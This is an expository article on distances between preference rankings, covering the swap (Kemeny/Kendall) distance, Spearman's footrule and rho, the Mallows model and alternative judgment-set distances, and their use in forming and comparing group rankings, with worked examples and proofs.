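# Distances between preference rankings and their use in comparing individual and group preferences

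## Rankings, group rankings and distances

A distance between rankings is a number that measures how much two orderings of the same options disagree, with zero meaning that they are identical. People use distances to compare the preferences of two individuals, two groups, or an individual and a group. They also use them to construct a group's ranking by finding the ordering closest to its members' rankings. The subject belongs mostly to social choice theory, the study of how individual votes, preferences or judgments combine into collective ones, though statisticians developed several of its main tools first.

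The psychologist Charles Spearman published a measure of association in 1904 and a "footrule" for correlation in 1906, both cited in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Spearman rho metric*. Kendall's *A new measure of rank correlation* (1938) proposed a coefficient for the relationship between two rankings of the same objects. In social choice, the central figure is the mathematician John Kemeny, who in 1959 defined a group's ranking by its distance from the members' rankings. Can and Storcken (2013) trace the swap distance, which counts the pairs of options that two rankings put in opposite orders, to both Kendall and Kemeny. *Accurate algorithms for identifying the median ranking* (2015) also credits Kendall with the first method for combining rankings into a consensus. That can be true only within statistics, since Jean-Charles de Borda and the Marquis de Condorcet were already arguing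 over the same problem in eighteenth-century France.

### Options, rankings and profiles

An option is anything being ranked, such as a candidate, a policy or a job applicant. A voter is any source of a ranking, including contest judges and, in some applications, criteria such as price. The number of options is m, and the number of voters is n.

A strict ranking puts all the options in order with no ties. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* gives three formal requirements: of any two different options, one ranks above the other; if Y ranks above W and W above Z, then Y ranks above Z; and no option ranks above itself. Three options allow six strict rankings: ABC, ACB, BAC, BCA, CAB and CBA, where ABC means A first, B second and C last. In general, m options allow m! (m factorial) strict rankings, so four options allow 24 and ten allow more than three and a half million.

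Voters often do not give every option its own place. In a ranking with ties, some options may share a place. In a seven-option example from *Metric geometry for ranking-based voting* (Duchin and Tapp, 2026), C comes first, A and D share the next place, B, F and G share the one after, and E comes last. A truncated ranking orders a voter's top few options and leaves the rest blank, as many ballots do in elections that ask for a ranking. Duchin and Tapp treat the blanks as a tie at the bottom, although a voter who leaves options blank may not be indifferent between them. Under this treatment, a voter who lists all but one of the options has ranked them all.

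A profile is the collection of all the voters' rankings. Most of the theory ignores who submitted which ranking and keeps only how many voters submitted each. A very small profile is enough to raise most of the questions in the subject:

| Number of voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 3 | ABC |
| 2 | BCA |

A group ranking is a single ranking that some method produces from a profile. Many elections need only a winner, but some groups need the whole order. Lederer, Peters and Wąs (2024), in *The Squared Kemeny Rule for Averaging Rankings*, give the example of a university hiring committee, which must rank more than its favourite applicant because it does not know who will accept the job.

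### Pairwise majorities and the cycle

One way to turn a profile into a group ranking is to compare the options two at a time and let the majority decide each pair. Among the five voters above, three against two prefer A to B, the same three prefer A to C, and all five prefer B to C. An option that beats every other option in these pairwise votes is called a Condorcet winner, after Condorcet, who advocated pairwise majority voting in 1785. A is the Condorcet winner here, even though two of the five voters rank it last.

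A Condorcet winner need not have many first places. In a 21-voter example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, eight voters put A first, seven put B first, six put C first and none put D first. C is the Condorcet winner, beating A by 13 to 8, B by 11 to 10 and D by 14 to 7. Borda's method chooses B because it adds up each candidate's votes across the pairwise contests instead of counting wins. B loses to C by one vote but beats D by 21 to 0, and finishes with 44 points to C's 38. Philosophers and political scientists still disagree about whether B or C has the better claim to win.

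There may also be no Condorcet winner. Suppose one third of a group ranks ABC, another third BCA and the last third CAB. Two thirds then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. Each voter's ordering is coherent, but the majority preferences form a cycle, so no ranking of the three options agrees with all three majorities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* presents this majority cycle as Condorcet's paradox.

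When majority results form a cycle, a group has to overrule at least one of them to get an ordering. Suppose that four of nine voters rank the options ABC, three rank them BCA and two rank them CAB. A beats B by 6 to 3, B beats C by 7 to 2, and C beats A by 5 to 4. Reversing any one of these results breaks the cycle. Reversing the last gives ABC and overrules five voters, while reversing either of the others would overrule six or seven. *A geometric examination of Kemeny's rule* argues that, with three options, reversing the result closest to a tie affects the fewest voters and gives the same ordering as Kemeny's method.

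As the political scientist Hannu Nurmi describes Kemeny's approach, a group whose members all submit the same ranking has an obvious collective ranking. Otherwise, the group looks for the ranking that all members could share with the fewest changes to their preferences. The number of changes works as a distance, so the group ranking is a median ranking, which is the ranking with the smallest total distance to all the voters' rankings, for a stated distance.

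Minimizing distance does not produce a single answer from a perfectly balanced profile. With three equal thirds, all the majorities are the same size, so overruling any of them adds the same distance and three rankings tie. Even after a group has settled on a distance, "nearest to everyone" can be read in more than one way. Kemeny also proposed minimizing the total of the squared distances, which gives one large disagreement more weight than several small ones. Lederer and colleagues have revived this method after almost everyone had ignored it for decades.

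### What makes a number a distance

A metric is a distance that meets three conditions. It is zero only between identical rankings. It is symmetric, so the distance from one ranking to another is the same as the distance back. It also obeys the triangle inequality, which means that going from one ranking to another through a third is never shorter than going directly.

The six strict rankings of three options are a convenient test case. They can be placed at the corners of a hexagon in the order ABC, BAC, BCA, CBA, CAB, ACB, so that each edge exchanges two neighbouring options. The distance between two rankings can then be defined as the number of edges on the shorter path between them. Duchin and Tapp draw this hexagon as part of a larger network that also includes truncated rankings.

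The distance from ABC to BCA is two steps. Going through BAC also takes two steps, one to BAC and one to BCA, so the triangle inequality holds with equality. Geometrically, BAC lies between the other two. It ranks B above A, as BCA does, and A above C, as ABC does, and it agrees with both wherever they agree with each other. Going through CBA takes four steps, three to CBA and one to BCA. No route between any two corners is shorter than the direct one.

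Plausible measures of disagreement can easily fail these tests. One such measure counts how many places the first voter's favourite drops in the second voter's ranking. From ABC to BCA it gives two, because A drops from first to third, but from BCA to ABC it gives one, because B drops from first to second. It also gives zero for ABC and ACB, which are different rankings. Squaring the number of steps on the hexagon avoids both faults but breaks the triangle inequality, because the square is four from ABC to BCA but only one from ABC to BAC and one from BAC to BCA. Squares can still be useful, as in Kemeny's second method.

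The triangle inequality implies that if two voters are each within one step of the group ranking, they are within two steps of each other. A group ranking that is close to every member is therefore evidence that the members are close to one another. But two voters who are equally far from the group ranking can have rankings that are anywhere from identical to far apart.

### What people compare

Comparing voters with each other is the basis for finding blocs, which are sets of voters with similar preferences. Duchin and Tapp sort ballots by choosing a small number of centres and assigning each ballot to the nearest one. They prove that the resulting groups are not arbitrary when the electorate is polarized enough. Suppose every ballot lies within a distance r of one of two centres, each centre has at least one ballot within r of it, and the centres are more than 4r apart. Then every pair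 of centres that minimizes the largest distance from a ballot to its assigned centre sorts the voters into the same two blocs.

They also applied their methods to more than 1,000 local elections in Scotland, grouping both voters and candidates without using party labels. They then checked the groupings against the labels and found that candidates of the same party overwhelmingly ended up together. A mismatch would not by itself have shown that the method had failed, because voters can form groups for reasons other than party.

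On a hiring committee, the distance between each member's ranking and the committee's final ranking shows who has given up most. Lederer and colleagues ask how large that distance can get for a ranking with a given share of the votes. Under Kemeny's usual method, if more than half of the committee submit the same ranking, that ranking is the result, and a member of the minority may see the exact reverse of their own order adopted. Lederer and colleagues think this suits elections but not a department that wants its range of interests to show in the list. Their objection depends on the purpose of the group ranking, which cannot be determined from a distance alone.

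A comparison of group with group might compare two polls of the same college football teams, one of coaches and one of sportswriters. The simplest approach measures the distance between the two final orders, but it ignores how much the voters within each group agree. Five voters who all submit ABC produce the same pairwise winners as the five voters in the table above, who are split three to two over where A belongs. Feigin and Alvo, in *Intergroup Diversity and Concordance for Ranking Data*, therefore compare whole populations of rankers. Each metric corresponds to a particular characteristic of a population, so the choice of metric determines which characteristic is compared, and they develop statistical tests of whether the populations share it.

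### Distances and correlation coefficients

Statisticians usually report the similarity of two rankings as a correlation coefficient, which runs from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for exact opposites. *A re‐examination of the Diaconis‐Graham inequality on the symmetric group* states the connection: a metric that does not depend on how one labels the options becomes a correlation coefficient after suitable standardization. The usual conversion is

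r = 1 − 2d/M,

where d is the distance and M is the largest value it can take for that number of options. On the hexagon M is 3, which gives these values:

| Ranking | Steps from ABC | Correlation with ABC |
|---|---|---|
| ABC | 0 | 1 |
| BAC, ACB | 1 | 1/3 |
| BCA, CAB | 2 | −1/3 |
| CBA | 3 | −1 |

Solving the formula for d gives d = M(1 − r)/2, so anyone who knows M can calculate the distance from the coefficient. The ranking with the smallest total distance to a set of voters therefore also has the highest average correlation with them.

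The coefficient is easier to interpret than the distance because it uses the same scale for any number of options. A distance of 2 is large on the hexagon, where the maximum is 3, but close to agreement with ten options, where the maximum is 45.

The coefficient is zero when the distance is half the maximum. For steps on the hexagon, zero means no relationship, since a ranking picked at random lies on average one and a half steps from ABC. For the footrule, which adds up the places that the options move, zero indicates mild agreement. Duchin and Tapp cite a result that two random rankings of m options, when m is large, have an average footrule of about m²/3, while a complete reversal gives the maximum, about m²/2. The footrule coefficient of unrelated rankings therefore averages about −1/3.

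Kendall accounted for chance by working out the values his coefficient takes between a given ranking and every possible ranking. With three options there are only six possible rankings, so two voters who rank at random will agree perfectly one time in six. A correlation of 1 between two voters' rankings of three options is therefore weak evidence of shared taste.

The group ranking for the five voters is whichever of the six possible orderings has the smallest total distance from their rankings, which is also the one with the highest average correlation. ABC matches three voters' rankings exactly but puts the other two's last choice first. BCA matches those two voters' rankings but puts the majority's favourite last. No voter submitted BAC, but it lies between the two submitted rankings on the hexagon.

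## Counting the pairs that two rankings order differently

The swap distance, K, is the number of pairs of options that two rankings put in opposite orders. For example, the four options in the rankings ABCD and BDAC form six pairs. Both rankings put A above C, B above C and B above D. They put the other three pairs, A and B, A and D, and C and D, in opposite orders, so K is 3.

The number of steps between two rankings on the hexagon of three-option rankings is their swap distance, because each edge swaps two neighbouring options and so reverses one pair. The idea predates the work of Kendall and Kemeny. Can and Storcken (2013), in *A re-characterization of the Kemeny distance*, trace its use to Gabriel Cramer's 1750 book on algebraic curves.

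### Reversed pairs, neighbour swaps and Kendall's tau

Farnoud, Milenkovic and Touri (2012), in *A Novel Distance-Based Approach to Constrained Rank Aggregation*, define the same distance as the smallest number of swaps of neighbouring options that turns one ranking into the other. The two definitions always give the same number. Swapping two neighbours changes their order and leaves every other pair alone, so removing K reversed pairs takes at least K swaps. K swaps are also enough. If a ranking differs from its target, it has two neighbours in the wrong order, because a ranking whose neighbours were all in the right order would already be the target. Swapping those two removes one reversed pair and creates none. For example, three swaps turn BDAC into ABCD, giving BADC, then ABDC, then ABCD.

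Allowing only neighbours to trade places can increase the distance. If any two options could trade places, a single exchange of B and D would turn ABCD into ADCB. The smallest number of such exchanges is the Cayley distance, which is 1 here. The swap distance is 3, because the two rankings order three pairs differently (B and C, B and D, and C and D).

The swap distance satisfies the triangle inequality because, if two rankings order a pair oppositely, any third ranking must differ from one of them on that pair. The distances from the third ranking to the other two therefore add up to at least the distance between those two.

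With m options there are m(m−1)/2 pairs, and a complete reversal changes all of them, which gives the maximum distance. Putting it into the usual conversion from distance to correlation gives Kendall's coefficient, tau:

τ = 1 − 4K/(m(m−1)).

Tau is the share of pairs on which two rankings agree minus the share on which they disagree. For ABCD and BDAC, the shares are equal and tau is 0. A tau of 0.6 between two rankings of ten options means they agree on 36 of the 45 pairs and disagree on nine. A ranking picked at random is as likely to reverse any given pair as to keep it, so tau averages 0 for unrelated rankings with any number of options.

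Published distances do not all use the same unit. Kemeny's original scale counts a reversed pair as 2, so that a pair tied in only one of the rankings can count as 1. Most authors who work with strict rankings halve the scale, so a reversed pair counts as 1 and a pair tied in only one ranking counts as one half.

### Kemeny's conditions

In 1959, Kemeny published an argument for counting pairs. He listed five conditions that a reasonable distance should meet and showed that only this distance meets them all. He stated the conditions for rankings with ties as well as strict ones.

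Kemeny required the distance to be a metric, so it must be symmetric. This excludes some functions that can meet his other conditions. For example, Can and Storcken consider a function that assigns 1 to a change from a strict order of two options to a tie, but 2 to the reverse change.

Kemeny's betweenness condition strengthens the triangle inequality by requiring distances to add up exactly whenever one ranking lies between two others. A ranking lies between two others if it agrees with them on every pair that they order the same way. For example, BAC lies between ABC and BCA because all three put B ahead of C, so the distance from ABC to BCA must equal the distance from ABC to BAC plus the distance from BAC to BCA. A crude measure that gives 1 to any two different rankings fails this condition, because the direct distance is 1 and the other two distances add up to 2.

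Neutrality means that renaming the options leaves every distance unchanged. A measure that counts each disagreement involving option A twice satisfies betweenness but not neutrality.

Reducibility means that if two rankings begin or end with the same options in the same order, deleting those options should not change the distance between the rankings. For example, the distance from ABCDE to ABDCE should equal the distance from CD to DC.

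Normalization only fixes the unit, by setting the smallest positive distance to 1.

The proof that only one distance satisfies these conditions uses two routes between opposite rankings. By neutrality, swapping the options in first and second place moves a ranking the same distance, whichever options they are. Let c₁ be that distance, and let c₂ be the distance for a swap between second and third place. One route from ABC to CBA goes through BAC and BCA and has length c₁ + c₂ + c₁. Another goes through ACB and CAB and has length c₂ + c₁ + c₂. Every ranking on either route lies between ABC and CBA, so betweenness makes both sums equal to the distance from ABC to CBA. Therefore c₁ equals c₂.

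The same argument works for any three consecutive places in a longer ranking, so swapping two neighbours produces the same distance anywhere in the ranking. If two strict rankings disagree on K pairs, K such swaps turn one into the other, and every intermediate ranking lies between the two. Their distance is therefore K times the distance for one swap, which normalization sets. The argument extends to ties because the ranking with C first and A and B tied lies midway between CAB and CBA.

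This proof never uses reducibility. The original proof, which Kemeny published with J. Laurie Snell in 1962, relied on it in almost every intermediate step. Can and Storcken were the first to show that the other four conditions are enough. Reducibility follows from those four because they make distance a count of reversed pairs, and options that both rankings treat identically add nothing to that count. Can and Storcken also give an example for each of the four conditions to show that it doesn't follow from the other three. The result strengthens Kemeny's case because the same distance now follows from fewer conditions that a critic could reject.

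A critic of this distance has to reject neutrality or betweenness, since few people would give up the metric conditions and normalization is only a choice of unit. In *Is the Preference of the Majority Representative?*, Bhattacharya and Gravel (2019) describe distances that become possible without neutrality, which give each pair of options its own weight and add up the weights of the reversed pairs. All such distances satisfy betweenness. Weights that depend on the places in a ranking, such as a larger weight for a swap at the top, keep neutrality but violate betweenness.

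### The Kemeny ranking

A Kemeny ranking is a ranking with the smallest total swap distance to the voters' rankings. *The Impossibility of Strategyproof Rank Aggregation* (2026) describes the Kemeny rule, which selects such a ranking, as perhaps the most prominent method of combining rankings.

The pairwise tally is enough to find it. Suppose a proposed group ranking puts X above Y. Every voter who prefers Y to X adds 1 to the total distance on account of that pair, and every voter who prefers X to Y adds nothing. Adding up pair by pair instead of voter by voter gives:

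cost of a ranking = the sum, over all pairs it orders X above Y, of the number of voters who prefer Y to X.

With three voters for ABC and two for BCA, the six possible orders have these costs:

| Group ranking | Overruled on A and B | Overruled on A and C | Overruled on B and C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABC | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| BAC | 3 | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| BCA | 3 | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| ACB | 2 | 2 | 5 | 9 |
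| CAB | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
| CBA | 3 | 3 | 5 | 11 |

ABC is the Kemeny ranking. It is two steps from each of two voters and matches the other three, for a total of four steps. BAC is only one step from every voter, but its total is five. Each of the five voters orders three pairs, so ABC differs from the voters' rankings on 4 of 15 comparisons. *Properties of the Mallows Model Depending on the Number of Alternatives* (2024) calls this share the normalized Kemeny score, which allows comparisons between profiles of different sizes.

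Several Kemeny rankings can tie even without a majority cycle. With one voter for ABC and one for BCA, the rankings ABC, BAC and BCA each have a total distance of 2 from the two votes, so choosing among them requires a further rule. Checking every order is easy with three options, but *Kemeny Rank Aggregation is NP-Hard for Three Voters* (2026) proves that the general problem is NP-hard even for three voters.

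### Agreement with majorities

Each pair adds separately to a group ranking's total distance from the individual rankings, and it adds the least when the group ranking orders it the way the majority does. If the majorities form no cycle, one ranking can match all of them, and that ranking has the smallest total distance.

A weaker guarantee still holds when there is a cycle. Young and Levenglick (1977), in *A Consistent Extension of Condorcet's Election Principle*, point out that a majority never opposes the order of two neighbours in a Kemeny ranking, because swapping them would reduce the total distance to the voters' rankings without affecting any other pair. A Condorcet winner therefore always comes first, since any option directly above it would be one that it beats. In the 21-voter election that B wins under Borda's method, the Kemeny ranking begins with C, the Condorcet winner.

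Kemeny did not choose between minimizing the total distance and minimizing the total of the squared distances. Young and Levenglick consider agreement with majorities an excellent reason to prefer the plain total. In the example with five voters, the squared distances add up to 8 for ABC, because two voters are two steps away, and to 5 for BAC. The squared method therefore puts B above A, although three of the five voters prefer A.

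Lederer and colleagues defend that result. They show that the squared method is the only one that satisfies neutrality, continuity, a consistency condition that Kemeny's usual method also satisfies, and proportionality for groups with just two distinct rankings. If the voters split three to two between ABC and BCA, a proportional result lies between those two rankings. The two sides disagree about whether a narrow majority should completely settle the order of a pair.

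The swap distance is not the only distance that respects majorities. Bhattacharya and Gravel allow the group's preference to be any set of pairwise comparisons, including a cyclic one. They prove that siding with every majority minimizes the total distance for every profile if and only if the distance satisfies betweenness. So when the majorities contain no cycles, the ranking that sides with all of them also minimizes the total for the distances that weight pairs unequally.

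When majority preferences form a cycle, giving one pair more weight than the others can change the group ranking. In the earlier example, nine voters split four, three and two between ABC, BCA and CAB. Kemeny's method overrules the one-vote majority for C over A and gives ABC. If a disagreement about A and C counted four times as much as any other, overruling that majority would carry a penalty of 4, while overruling the three-vote majority for A over B would carry a penalty of only 3, so the result would be BCA. Neutrality rules out giving one pair extra weight in this way.

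### Merging two electorates

Young and Levenglick's main result is that Kemeny's rule is the only method for producing group rankings that has three properties, none of which refers to distance: neutrality, agreement with majorities on alternatives ranked next to each other, and consistency, which more recent authors call reinforcement. If two committees vote separately and their sets of winning rankings overlap, a consistent method gives the combined committee exactly the rankings in the overlap. Kemeny's rule is consistent because a ranking's total distance from the combined committee's votes is the sum of its totals for the two committees, so a ranking that minimizes both totals also minimizes their sum.

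The positive result is surprising because they also prove that no method for choosing winners can satisfy both consistency and Condorcet's principle. Suppose three voters form the cycle ABC, BCA and CAB, and the method names A as a winner, perhaps along with others. Seven more voters join them, four with ACB and three with CAB. A is the Condorcet winner among these seven, so a consistent method must name A alone when all ten vote together. But among the ten, A and C tie at five votes each, A beats B by 9 to 1 and C beats B by 8 to 2, so Condorcet's principle requires a tie between A and C. If the method names B or C in the cycle instead, the same construction works with the options renamed.

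The contradiction does not arise when whole rankings are compared. The Kemeny rankings for the cycle are ABC, BCA and CAB, and the only one for the seven voters is ACB. Because the two sets share no ranking, consistency does not restrict the result for the combined group, whose Kemeny rankings are ACB and CAB.

Consistency for rankings means that when two committees separately arrive at the same full ranking, pooling their votes produces that ranking too. It guarantees nothing when the committees agree only on who should come first, and under Kemeny's rule their shared winner can lose once the votes are pooled. For a body that needs just one winner, agreement on first place may be the more important kind to preserve.

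Young and Levenglick also prove a stronger version that assumes much less about majorities. It requires only that an option which ties with every other option one on one can trade places with any neighbour in the result. Only three rules satisfy this condition along with neutrality and consistency: one that always returns every possible ranking, Kemeny's rule, and one that returns Kemeny's rankings in reverse order. Requiring that a group of one person get that person's own ranking then leaves only Kemeny's rule.

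Consistency also counts against some rival rules. *A partial taxonomy of judgment aggregation rules, and their properties* (2015) lists six rules for combining yes-or-no judgments that fail it.

*Rank Aggregation Using Scoring Rules* (2022) restates a later theorem of Young's, from 1988: Kemeny's rule is the only one that treats voters alike and options alike, respects unanimity, is consistent, and is independent at the top and at the bottom. Independence at the top means that removing the first-placed option leaves the order of the others unchanged, and independence at the bottom means the same for the last-placed option.

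The nine-voter cycle shows how limited this protection is. Its Kemeny ranking is ABC. If A or C drops out, the other two keep their order, but if B drops out, C beats A by 5 to 4 and their order reverses. Kemeny's rule therefore fails the much stronger requirement that the order of A and C never depend on B.

### Rankings as noisy observations

A different defence treats the voters as judges who are trying to identify a correct ranking and sometimes make mistakes. The group ranking is then an estimate. The standard version uses a probability model that the statistician Colin Mallows proposed in 1957. If the correct ranking is σ, a judge submits the ranking π with probability

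P(π) = q^K(π,σ) / Z,

where K(π,σ) is the swap distance between π and σ, and q is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how noisy the judges are. A small q keeps most rankings close to σ, and a q of 1 makes every ranking equally likely. Some authors write the same model with e^(−φ) in place of q, as *Partition-Mallows Model and Its Inference for Rank Aggregation* (2021) does, so that a larger φ means more reliable judges.

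Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. *The Entropy and Crossentropy of Generalized Mallows Models* (2025) gives its closed form:

Z = (1 + q)(1 + q + q²) … (1 + q + … + q^(m−1)).

For three options this expands to 1 + 2q + 2q² + q³, whose coefficients are the numbers of rankings at distances 0, 1, 2 and 3 on the hexagon. If q is one half and the correct ranking is ABC, a judge submits ABC with probability 8/21, BAC or ACB with probability 4/21 each, BCA or CAB with probability 2/21 each, and CBA with probability 1/21.

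The model arises when a judge compares the options two at a time and gets each comparison right with probability p, independently of the others. If the results contain a cycle, the judge starts again. A ranking with K mistakes then has a probability proportional to ((1−p)/p)^K, which is Mallows's formula with q = (1−p)/p. If the judge is right two times out of three, q is one half.

If several judges submit rankings independently, their probabilities multiply and the distances in the exponents add. The probability of the whole profile is q raised to the total distance, divided by Z once for each judge. Since q is less than 1, this probability is highest when the total distance is smallest. The Kemeny ranking, which minimizes the total distance, is therefore the maximum-likelihood estimate of the correct ranking for every q between 0 and 1.

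How far to trust the estimate depends on q. Summed over the five voters, ABC has 4 pairwise disagreements and BAC has 5, so ABC makes the profile 1/q times as probable as BAC does. This ratio is 2 if q is 0.5 but only about 1.1 if q is 0.9. If all six orders were equally likely beforehand and q is 0.5, the probability that ABC is correct is 128/231, or about 55 per cent. The method returns ABC for both values of q, and its answer doesn't show how close the decision was.

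Young's *Optimal Group Decisions* contrasts this search for a true ranking with the view that opinions differ because values differ, so a group needs a fair compromise. Under suitable conditions, both approaches lead to the same method, which Condorcet had already proposed in rudimentary form. This makes the method attractive for a committee that cannot say whether its members disagree about facts or values.

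As an argument for the swap distance, though, the estimate is partly circular, because the formula for the judges' mistakes already contains that distance. Using another distance would give another model, and the median ranking under that distance would be its best estimate, at least when Z does not depend on which ranking is correct. The argument is therefore only as good as the model's account of how judges make mistakes. Judges should find it easier to tell the best option from the worst than from the second best, and the model allows for this to a degree. With three options and q at one half, a judge reverses first and second place with probability 7/21 and first and last place with probability 5/21. Someone who thinks the gap should be much wider has a reason to use a different model.

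The swap distance is also used partly because it is convenient. *On A Mallows-type Model For (Ranked) Choices* (2022) notes that other common distances lack such a simple expression for Z and require a sum over all m! rankings. *Non-Parametric Bayesian Inference for Partial Orders with Ties from Rank Data* (2024) reports that the statistician Persi Diaconis recommended Kendall's measure in 1988 for its interpretability, tractability, invariance, sensitivity and available theory. Several of these properties make the measure useful to work with but do not show that judges err in the way it implies.

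### Do all pairs deserve the same weight?

The swap distance counts every reversal equally, wherever it occurs in the ranking. Farnoud and colleagues object to this, using the Economist Intelligence Unit's list of the world's ten best cities to live in as an example. Melbourne was first, Vienna second, Toronto fourth and Calgary fifth. Swapping Melbourne and Vienna gives a swap distance of 1, as does swapping Toronto and Calgary, but the first swap changes the winner, while a reader may need some time to notice the second.

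They also cite evidence from search engines, where the gap in clicks between the first and second results is much larger than the gaps between results further down, so a swap at the top redirects far more traffic. They also object that the swap distance ignores how similar the options are. It counts swapping Toronto and Calgary the same as swapping Melbourne and Vienna, even though the first two cities are in the same country and the other two are on different continents.

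The swap distance reflects how far an option moves. An option that climbs from tenth place to first passes nine others and adds 9 to the distance. But the distance does not depend on where on the list a move of a given length takes place.

The main objection to weighting swaps by position is that a ranking can be off every shortest route between two others even if it never disagrees with both of them on the same pair. Suppose a swap of first and second place has weight 2 and a swap of second and third has weight 1. The route from ABC to CBA through BAC and BCA then has a total weight of 5, and the route through ACB and CAB has a total weight of 4. If the distance is the smaller total, BAC no longer lies on a shortest route from ABC to CBA, although there is no pair on which it disagrees with both rankings. Weighting pairs by the similarity of the options avoids this problem but gives up neutrality.

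This reply shows what is lost by using the weights, but someone may reasonably accept that loss. A search company that cares about clicks has little reason to insist on betweenness, while a committee has more reason to if its whole list will be used or if it wants every pairwise comparison to count equally. *On A Mallows-type Model For (Ranked) Choices* proposes a rival distance that puts more weight on disagreements near the top, and reports that it is difficult to say on axiomatic grounds which of the two is better.

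*Beyond Pairwise Comparisons in Social Choice* (2019) examines a less direct way to stress the top, by comparing favourites within larger sets as well as within pairs. Three options form three pairs and one set of three. Swapping A and B in the ranking ABC changes the favourite in two sets, {A, B} and {A, B, C}, while swapping B and C changes it only in {B, C}. The resulting group rule is still neutral and consistent, but it does not always put a Condorcet winner first. By Young and Levenglick's theorem, any neutral and consistent rule other than Kemeny's must give up some agreement with majorities.

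### Are linked disagreements counted more than once?

Preferences about different pairs are not independent. Someone who ranks A above B and B above C, and then decides that C is better than A, must also put C above B. Counting both changes may look like counting one change of mind twice.

In *A measure of distance between judgment sets*, Duddy and Piggins (2011) develop this objection for judgments in general. Suppose two people both accept a claim p. One also accepts q and therefore "p and q", while the other rejects q and therefore "p and q". They differ on two statements, but Duddy and Piggins would count one disagreement, because the second difference follows from the first given that both people accept p.

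Their alternative links two positions if no other coherent position lies between them. Linked positions are at distance 1, and the distance between any other two is the number of links on the shortest route. They prove that this is the only metric that sets the distance between linked positions at 1 and, whenever two positions have others between them, makes distances add up through at least one of those.

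The choice of distance can change a group's decision. Suppose that two of seven people accept both p and q, two accept only p, and three accept only q, and that the group adopts the position with the smallest total distance from theirs. If each statement counts separately, including "p and q", the total is 8 for accepting only q and 10 for accepting both, so the group accepts only q. Under Duddy and Piggins's distance, the totals are 6 and 5, so the group accepts both.

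For rankings, the difference shows in the route from ABC to CBA when ties are allowed. With the options in a tie in parentheses, and with each move into or out of a tie counting as one step, Kemeny's distance takes six steps:

ABC → A(BC) → ACB → (AC)B → CAB → C(AB) → CBA.

Duddy and Piggins's takes four:

ABC → A(BC) → (ABC) → C(AB) → CBA.

The saving comes from the move between A(BC) and (ABC). This move changes two comparisons, A with B and A with C. No ranking lies between A(BC) and (ABC), because while B and C remain tied, A cannot tie with one without tying with the other.

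This distance violates Kemeny's betweenness condition. BAC lies between ABC and CBA, and on the same scale it is 2 steps from ABC and 4 from CBA. These distances add up to 6, but the direct distance from ABC to CBA is 4. Duddy and Piggins accept this because they require distances to add up through some compromise between two rankings, not through every one.

Their objection does not apply to strict rankings. If ties are not allowed, their distance equals the swap distance, because any change that reverses several pairs can be made one pair at a time, with a coherent ranking at each step. For example, moving C from last to first in ABC reverses two pairs. C cannot pass A without passing B, but it can pass B first, which gives the coherent ranking ACB.

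A critic could also object that a single piece of news can produce a large swap distance. If a hiring committee reads one excellent reference and moves a candidate from tenth place to first, the swap distance between its old and new rankings is nine. Duddy and Piggins's distance is also nine if the committee allows no ties. A measure of how many options have to move would count this as one change, but it would treat a climb of nine places the same as a climb of one. The swap distance measures how much two rankings disagree, regardless of how many reasons caused the disagreement.

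## Adding up how far each option moves

Someone comparing two shortlists by hand is unlikely to go through every pair of names. It is more natural to find each name on both lists and see how far it has moved. The footrule, F, adds up the number of places that the options move between two rankings. The squared displacement, S, squares each move before adding. If option i has place aᵢ in one ranking and place bᵢ in the other, then

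F = Σ |aᵢ − bᵢ| and S = Σ (aᵢ − bᵢ)².

From ABCD to BDAC, A drops two places, B rises one, C drops one and D rises two. The footrule F is therefore 2 + 1 + 1 + 2 = 6, and S is 4 + 1 + 1 + 4 = 10. The total number of places gained always equals the total lost, so F is always even, and some authors halve it. Sen (2011) lists search engines, genomics and litigation among the footrule's more recent uses.

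### Spearman's rho and the triangle inequality

Squared displacement is largest for a complete reversal, when it equals m(m²−1)/3. Putting that maximum into the usual conversion from distance to correlation gives Spearman's rho:

ρ = 1 − 6S/(m(m²−1)).

For ABCD and BDAC, rho is 1 − 60/60, or 0. *Accurate algorithms for identifying the median ranking* points out that rho is the ordinary product-moment correlation, with places treated as scores. The squared displacement between two random rankings averages half its maximum, so rho, like Kendall's tau, averages 0 when the rankings are unrelated.

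Squared displacement, S, is not a metric. It is 2 from ABC to BAC and 2 from BAC to BCA, but 6 from ABC to BCA, so the route through BAC is shorter than the direct one. The square root of S is a metric, because it is the straight-line distance between rankings when the places of A, B and C are treated as coordinates. ABC is then the point (1, 2, 3) and BCA is (3, 1, 2). The direct distance between them is about 2.45, and the distance through BAC is about 2.83.

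The footrule needs no such repair, because it adds up ordinary distances along a line. Its maximum is m²/2, rounded down, and many rankings can be that far from a given ranking. In *A new inequality related to the Diaconis-Graham inequalities*, Hadjicostas and Monico (2015) state that, with an even number of options, two rankings are this far apart exactly when every option in the top half of one is in the bottom half of the other. ABCD is 8 from its reversal (DCBA) and also from CDAB, which keeps A above B and C above D. The squared displacements sum to 20 for DCBA and 16 for CDAB.

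CDAB has the lower sum of squares (S) because all its options move equally far. For a given footrule F, S is at least F²/m, with equality only when every option moves the same number of places. That is often impossible. With six options and a footrule of 12, each would have to move two places, and no ranking does this. *The exact Spearman rho–footrule region via optimal transport* (Ansari and Rockel, 2026) sharpens the inequality to allow for such cases. In this example, it raises the lower bound from 24 to about 24.95, and since S is always even, S must be at least 26.

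### What counts as a compromise

*Priority Ranking and Consensus Formation* (Cook and Seiford, 1978) represents each ranking by a list of the options' places, sets out axioms for a distance between such lists, and proves that only the footrule satisfies them. Kemeny had earlier proved a similar result for the swap distance.

Kemeny's betweenness condition cannot be one of those axioms, because the footrule violates it. BAC lies between ABC and CBA when the rankings are compared pair by pair. But the footrule distances from ABC to BAC and from BAC to CBA are 2 and 4, which add up to 6, while the distance from ABC to CBA is only 4. The footrule satisfies a different version of the condition, in which a ranking lies between two others if each option's position is at or between its positions in the other two. BAC lies between ABC and BCA in this sense. It does not lie between ABC and CBA, because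 both put B second and BAC puts B first.

Suppose two voters submit the rankings ABC and CBA. They order every pair of options differently, so all six possible group rankings tie under the swap distance. The footrule does not tie all six, because both voters put B in the middle. The total footrule distance to the two voters' rankings is 4 for ABC and CBA, which keep B there, and 6 for the other four.

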